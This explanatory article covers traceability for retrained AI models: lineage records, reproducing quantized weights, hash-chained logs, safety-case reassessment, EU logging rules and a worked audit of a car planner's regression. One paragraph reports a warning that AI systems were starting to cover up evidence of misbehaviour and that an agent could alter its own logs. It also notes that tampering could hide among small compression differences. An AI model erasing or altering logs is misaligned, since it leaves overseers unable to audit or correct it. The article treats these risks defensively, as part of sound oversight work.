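A bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as data sets, software libraries and any earlier model that training started from. If someone discovers that a public data set labels motorcycles as bicycles, the maker can look up which planner versions used it.

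Lineage records show how the training inputs became the finished weights. The appliedAI Institute suggests giving every data set and training run a unique identifier, so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model. An auditor can use the same records to check whether the test data was independent of the training data. If the maker hashed each recording separately, the auditor can search for recordings that appear in both sets. Two clips filmed a second apart have different hashes even though they look almost the same, so the maker also has to record the drive during which each clip was filmed.

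### When the signed model isn't the one that runs

People who run language models on their own computers often use compressed copies, which may store each weight in about four bits. Someone other than the model's developer usually makes these copies. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. None included enough information about how its publisher made the copies to let an outsider reproduce one exactly.

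Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four of the collections. With only the published information, they could not reproduce any file in a popular four-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight target files matched exactly on one kind of processor, and five of eight on another. One detail was a compiler setting that affects rounding when the program multiplies and then adds.

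The carmaker faces the same issue when it compresses the planner to fit the car's computer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every transformation of this kind needs a new hash and a new signature. Signing the compressed file shows only who produced it. To show that it came from the tested weights, an outsider has to repeat the compression and get the same hash. If honest attempts give slightly different files, someone can hide tampering among the differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that evenly scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass unnoticed, and more if the outsider has to allow for a wider range of computers. A maker that tests the compressed file itself can use those test results without proving that the file came from the original weights, but it still needs that proof to use evidence about the original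 weights.

### Why the old version has to stay runnable

Compression is a short calculation compared with training, which can take millions of steps. Training rarely produces identical weights twice, even with the same data, code and random seed, largely because computers round their results.

The processors used for training split each sum among thousands of units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, which can change the rounded result. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. In training, such a difference means the next step starts from slightly different weights, and the differences can grow. Engineers can often force a fixed order if they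 accept somewhat slower training, but a new chip or software library may change the order again.

Keeping the data and training recipe is therefore not enough to preserve a version. A rebuilt version 13 of the planner could differ from the original on the case an auditor is investigating, just as Miller and Blume's retrained models differed on individual patients.

The maker has to store the original weights along with everything needed to run them, including the libraries and either a spare car computer or an accurate emulator. A planner with 100 million four-byte weights takes up 400 MB, so ten years of monthly versions would fit in 48 GB, but keeping old hardware working is harder. The maker can store a few hundred inputs with the outputs that version 13 gave, and rerun the inputs every year to check that the archived copy still gives the same outputs.

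### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

For each decision, the gate's log should contain the time, the hash of the running software, the measured speed and distance, the planner's proposal, and what the gate did and why. At ten decisions a second and 200 bytes each, the log grows by 7.2 MB an hour.

Camera recordings are far larger, so the maker might save only the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. That would leave out the gate's worst failures, when it should have taken over but did not. The maker should also save recordings around collisions and sudden braking by the driver, plus a random sample of ordinary driving.

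After an accident, the maker has a motive to alter the log. A hash chain makes alterations detectable because each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits entry 5,000, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 5,001. The maker could recalculate every later entry to hide the edit, so the car should also send its latest hash to an outside party, such as the regulator, once a day. Any change to earlier entries would produce a hash that differs from the regulator's copy. The regulator stores only 64 characters per car per day and learns nothing about where the owner drove.

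An auditor sometimes needs to confirm one entry without seeing the rest. The logging program can hash the entries in pairs, then hash those results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. In a log of a million entries, 20 intermediate hashes are enough to prove that an entry is in the log.

Public logs can protect signatures in a similar way. According to *Sentry* (2025), the software-signing system Sigstore logs identities and signatures and checks that log when verifying a file. If a maker used such a log and signed two different files as version 14, anyone watching the log could notice.

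A hash chain protects log entries only after the car has written them. It can't correct a distance the car measured wrongly or recover an entry the car never wrote. Numbering the entries and writing one at fixed intervals at least makes gaps visible.

A software agent with enough access could also alter the log itself. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and called for monitoring tools to get the same protection as security-critical systems. The logging program therefore needs to be as well isolated from the learned component as the gate is.

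### Which claims survive retraining

A version's safety case should explain why the version was judged safe, and retraining can invalidate some of those reasons. Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS for building the safety case of a learned component. The method's six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and the part of the safety argument that uses it.

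*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, by Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at York, states that current practice would require developers to repeat all six stages after every retraining. The paper proposes transfer assurance instead, in which developers repeat only the parts that the change affects.

When engineers write the original safety case, they look for assumptions that could stop being true and set up a monitor for each. If they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, for example, they need a monitor that detects other voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the engineers want to improve the model, they work out which claims are in doubt and explain their reasoning in a change impact report. Sometimes they can solve the problem by restricting where the system operates. If they have to retrain, they choose the training method and the new evidence together,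 to keep as much of the old argument as possible.

For a carmaker that retrains only the planner, the report might look like this:

| Claim in the safety case | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| The hand-written controller can stop the car from any recoverable state | Keep the proof, if the brakes and controller are the same |
| The gate's limits on sensor error hold | Keep the evidence if it covers every planner; otherwise measure again |
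| The training recordings have correct labels | Check only the new recordings |
| The planner runs fast enough on the car's computer | Test again |
| The planner drives well enough in each scenario | Test every scenario again |
| Takeovers are rare enough that sudden braking is an acceptable risk | Measure the rate again |

Most of the savings come from claims about other parts of the car. Picardi and colleagues hope to save work on the network too, by freezing some of its layers and retraining the rest. Engineers might then not need to reassess the old data or the frozen layers. But the planner's output still passes through the retrained layers, so any of its decisions could change, and the old test results for the whole network no longer apply. Picardi and colleagues acknowledged in their 2023 proposal that they did not yet have a strategy for partly assuring incrementally retrained models.

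### Europe's logging duty

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems when its delayed rules take effect. Cars come under separate EU vehicle law, so the duty does not apply directly to the motorway car.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. The article lists in detail what to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act does not specify which data other systems must record.

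Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, according to a guide by the software company Flux Point Studios. If a rejected applicant challenges a recruitment system's decision nine months later, the documents describing an update should still exist, but the log of what the system did may be gone. A provider that uses an old version's record to justify a new version should keep the old logs for at least as long as it relies on them.

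Two draft standards would add more detail. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, describes the international one, ISO/IEC 24970. Under the draft, logs should cover routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. When something goes wrong, the log should also include any retries, the fallback that took over and the steps to recovery. The draft sets no fixed format, so an auditor may need the maker's own software to read the log.

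The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on events that could indicate a substantial modification and on reassessing which events to log. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the draft builds on the international standard and links it to the Act, so that a provider who follows the draft can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

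### Tracing an unexpected takeover

Suppose the carmaker releases version 14 of its planner on a Monday. On Friday a car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry motorway brakes hard for a stationary lorry, and the car behind almost hits it. The owner complains, and an outside auditor investigates.

The auditor first checks the car's log against the hash that the regulator received on Friday night. They match, so nobody has altered the log since then. The measured distance at the takeover was 44.2 m. Subtracting the gate's 1.5 m allowance left 42.7 m, just below the required 42.8 m, so the gate followed its rules. The auditor then needs to find out why the planner was still proposing to hold its speed so close to the lorry.

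The software hash in the log matches the signed list for version 14, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. The lineage shows that the maker trained version 14 from version 13's weights after adding 60,000 recordings of busy junctions. The auditor runs both stored versions of the planner on the camera and lidar data from before the takeover. Version 13 starts to brake 90 m from the lorry, and version 14 does not. The auditor can't tell from the recording how version 13's stop would have ended.

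Next the auditor looks at how often the gate had to take over in the release tests:

| Test cases | Takeovers, version 13 | Takeovers, version 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at junctions | 100 | 40 |
| 500 with a stationary vehicle ahead | 10 | 40 |
| 4,500 others | 20 | 20 |
| All 10,000 | 130 | 100 |

Version 14 passed because the pass mark was to need no more takeovers in total than the old version. But its takeover rate for stationary vehicles had risen from 2% to 8%. The auditor reruns those 500 cases on both versions and gets the same counts as the test record, so the record is accurate.

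The approval record shows that a reviewer noticed the increase but accepted it because the car had stopped in time in all 40 cases and the safety case claimed there would be at most three takeovers per 100 hours of driving. The change impact report listed that claim as unaffected, but the evidence for it came from version 13. Fleet logs show 200 takeovers in the last 10,000 hours of version 13 and 500 in the first 10,000 hours of version 14. The rate has risen from two per 100 hours to five, so the claim is no longer true.

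The auditor can now report that the gate worked, the planner got worse at one task, and the maker approved the planner using evidence that no longer applied. The records don't prove that the junction recordings caused the change. To test that, the maker would have to retrain several times with the recordings and several times without them, since any retraining can alter behaviour. In the meantime, the maker can restore version 13 and set a separate limit for stationary vehicles.

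If the maker had kept only the totals, version 14 would have looked like an improvement. Without a runnable copy of version 13, the auditor could not have told whether the planner had got worse or the scene was simply difficult.

### Who inspects

The first check usually comes from inside the company. Favarò and colleagues report that at Waymo, a team separate from the people who run the safety methods writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This makes it harder for people to approve their own work, but the check is still internal.

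Public authorities have legal powers that a company can't withdraw. *Article 74* of the EU's AI Act lets them get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and test data, where relevant and necessary for their task. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights, so an authority that wanted to run an old version might have to rely on its general powers over products.

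Much of the outside inspection of the most advanced AI models depends on agreements with the developers. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, reading drafts and obtaining further evidence in writing and in conversation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the several participating developers approved which private information METR could disclose. An evaluator who works this way can miss a record that nobody mentions.

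In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, with company computers and office space. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but it cannot veto METR's findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. By then OpenAI had promised to introduce a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

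Anthropic's conditions for such evaluators are expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Independence looks hardest to achieve while the companies choose who examines them. Capacity is another problem. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Well-linked records would help because a small team could pick one update and trace it from start to finish, as the car's auditor did.

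### Procedure and safety

A common objection to this record-keeping is that it shows only that a company followed its procedure. The carmaker could sign every file, protect every log and document every approval, and still release a planner that hits motorcyclists. Reviewers can also mistake a complete file for evidence that the car is safe.

The objection is right about records that contain only signatures and ticked boxes. Case-by-case results and runnable versions are more useful, because an outsider can use them to show that the maker was wrong. In the example, every procedure had been followed and every document was accurate, but the records still revealed a false safety claim within a week of release.

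An outsider can check the maker's test results without repeating all of them. If the outsider reruns 300 of 10,000 test cases, chosen at random, and finds no discrepancies, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the recorded results are wrong. This confirms that the maker reported its tests honestly, but the tests may have left out situations that matter. The outsider should therefore also run new cases the maker has never seen on both the old and new versions.
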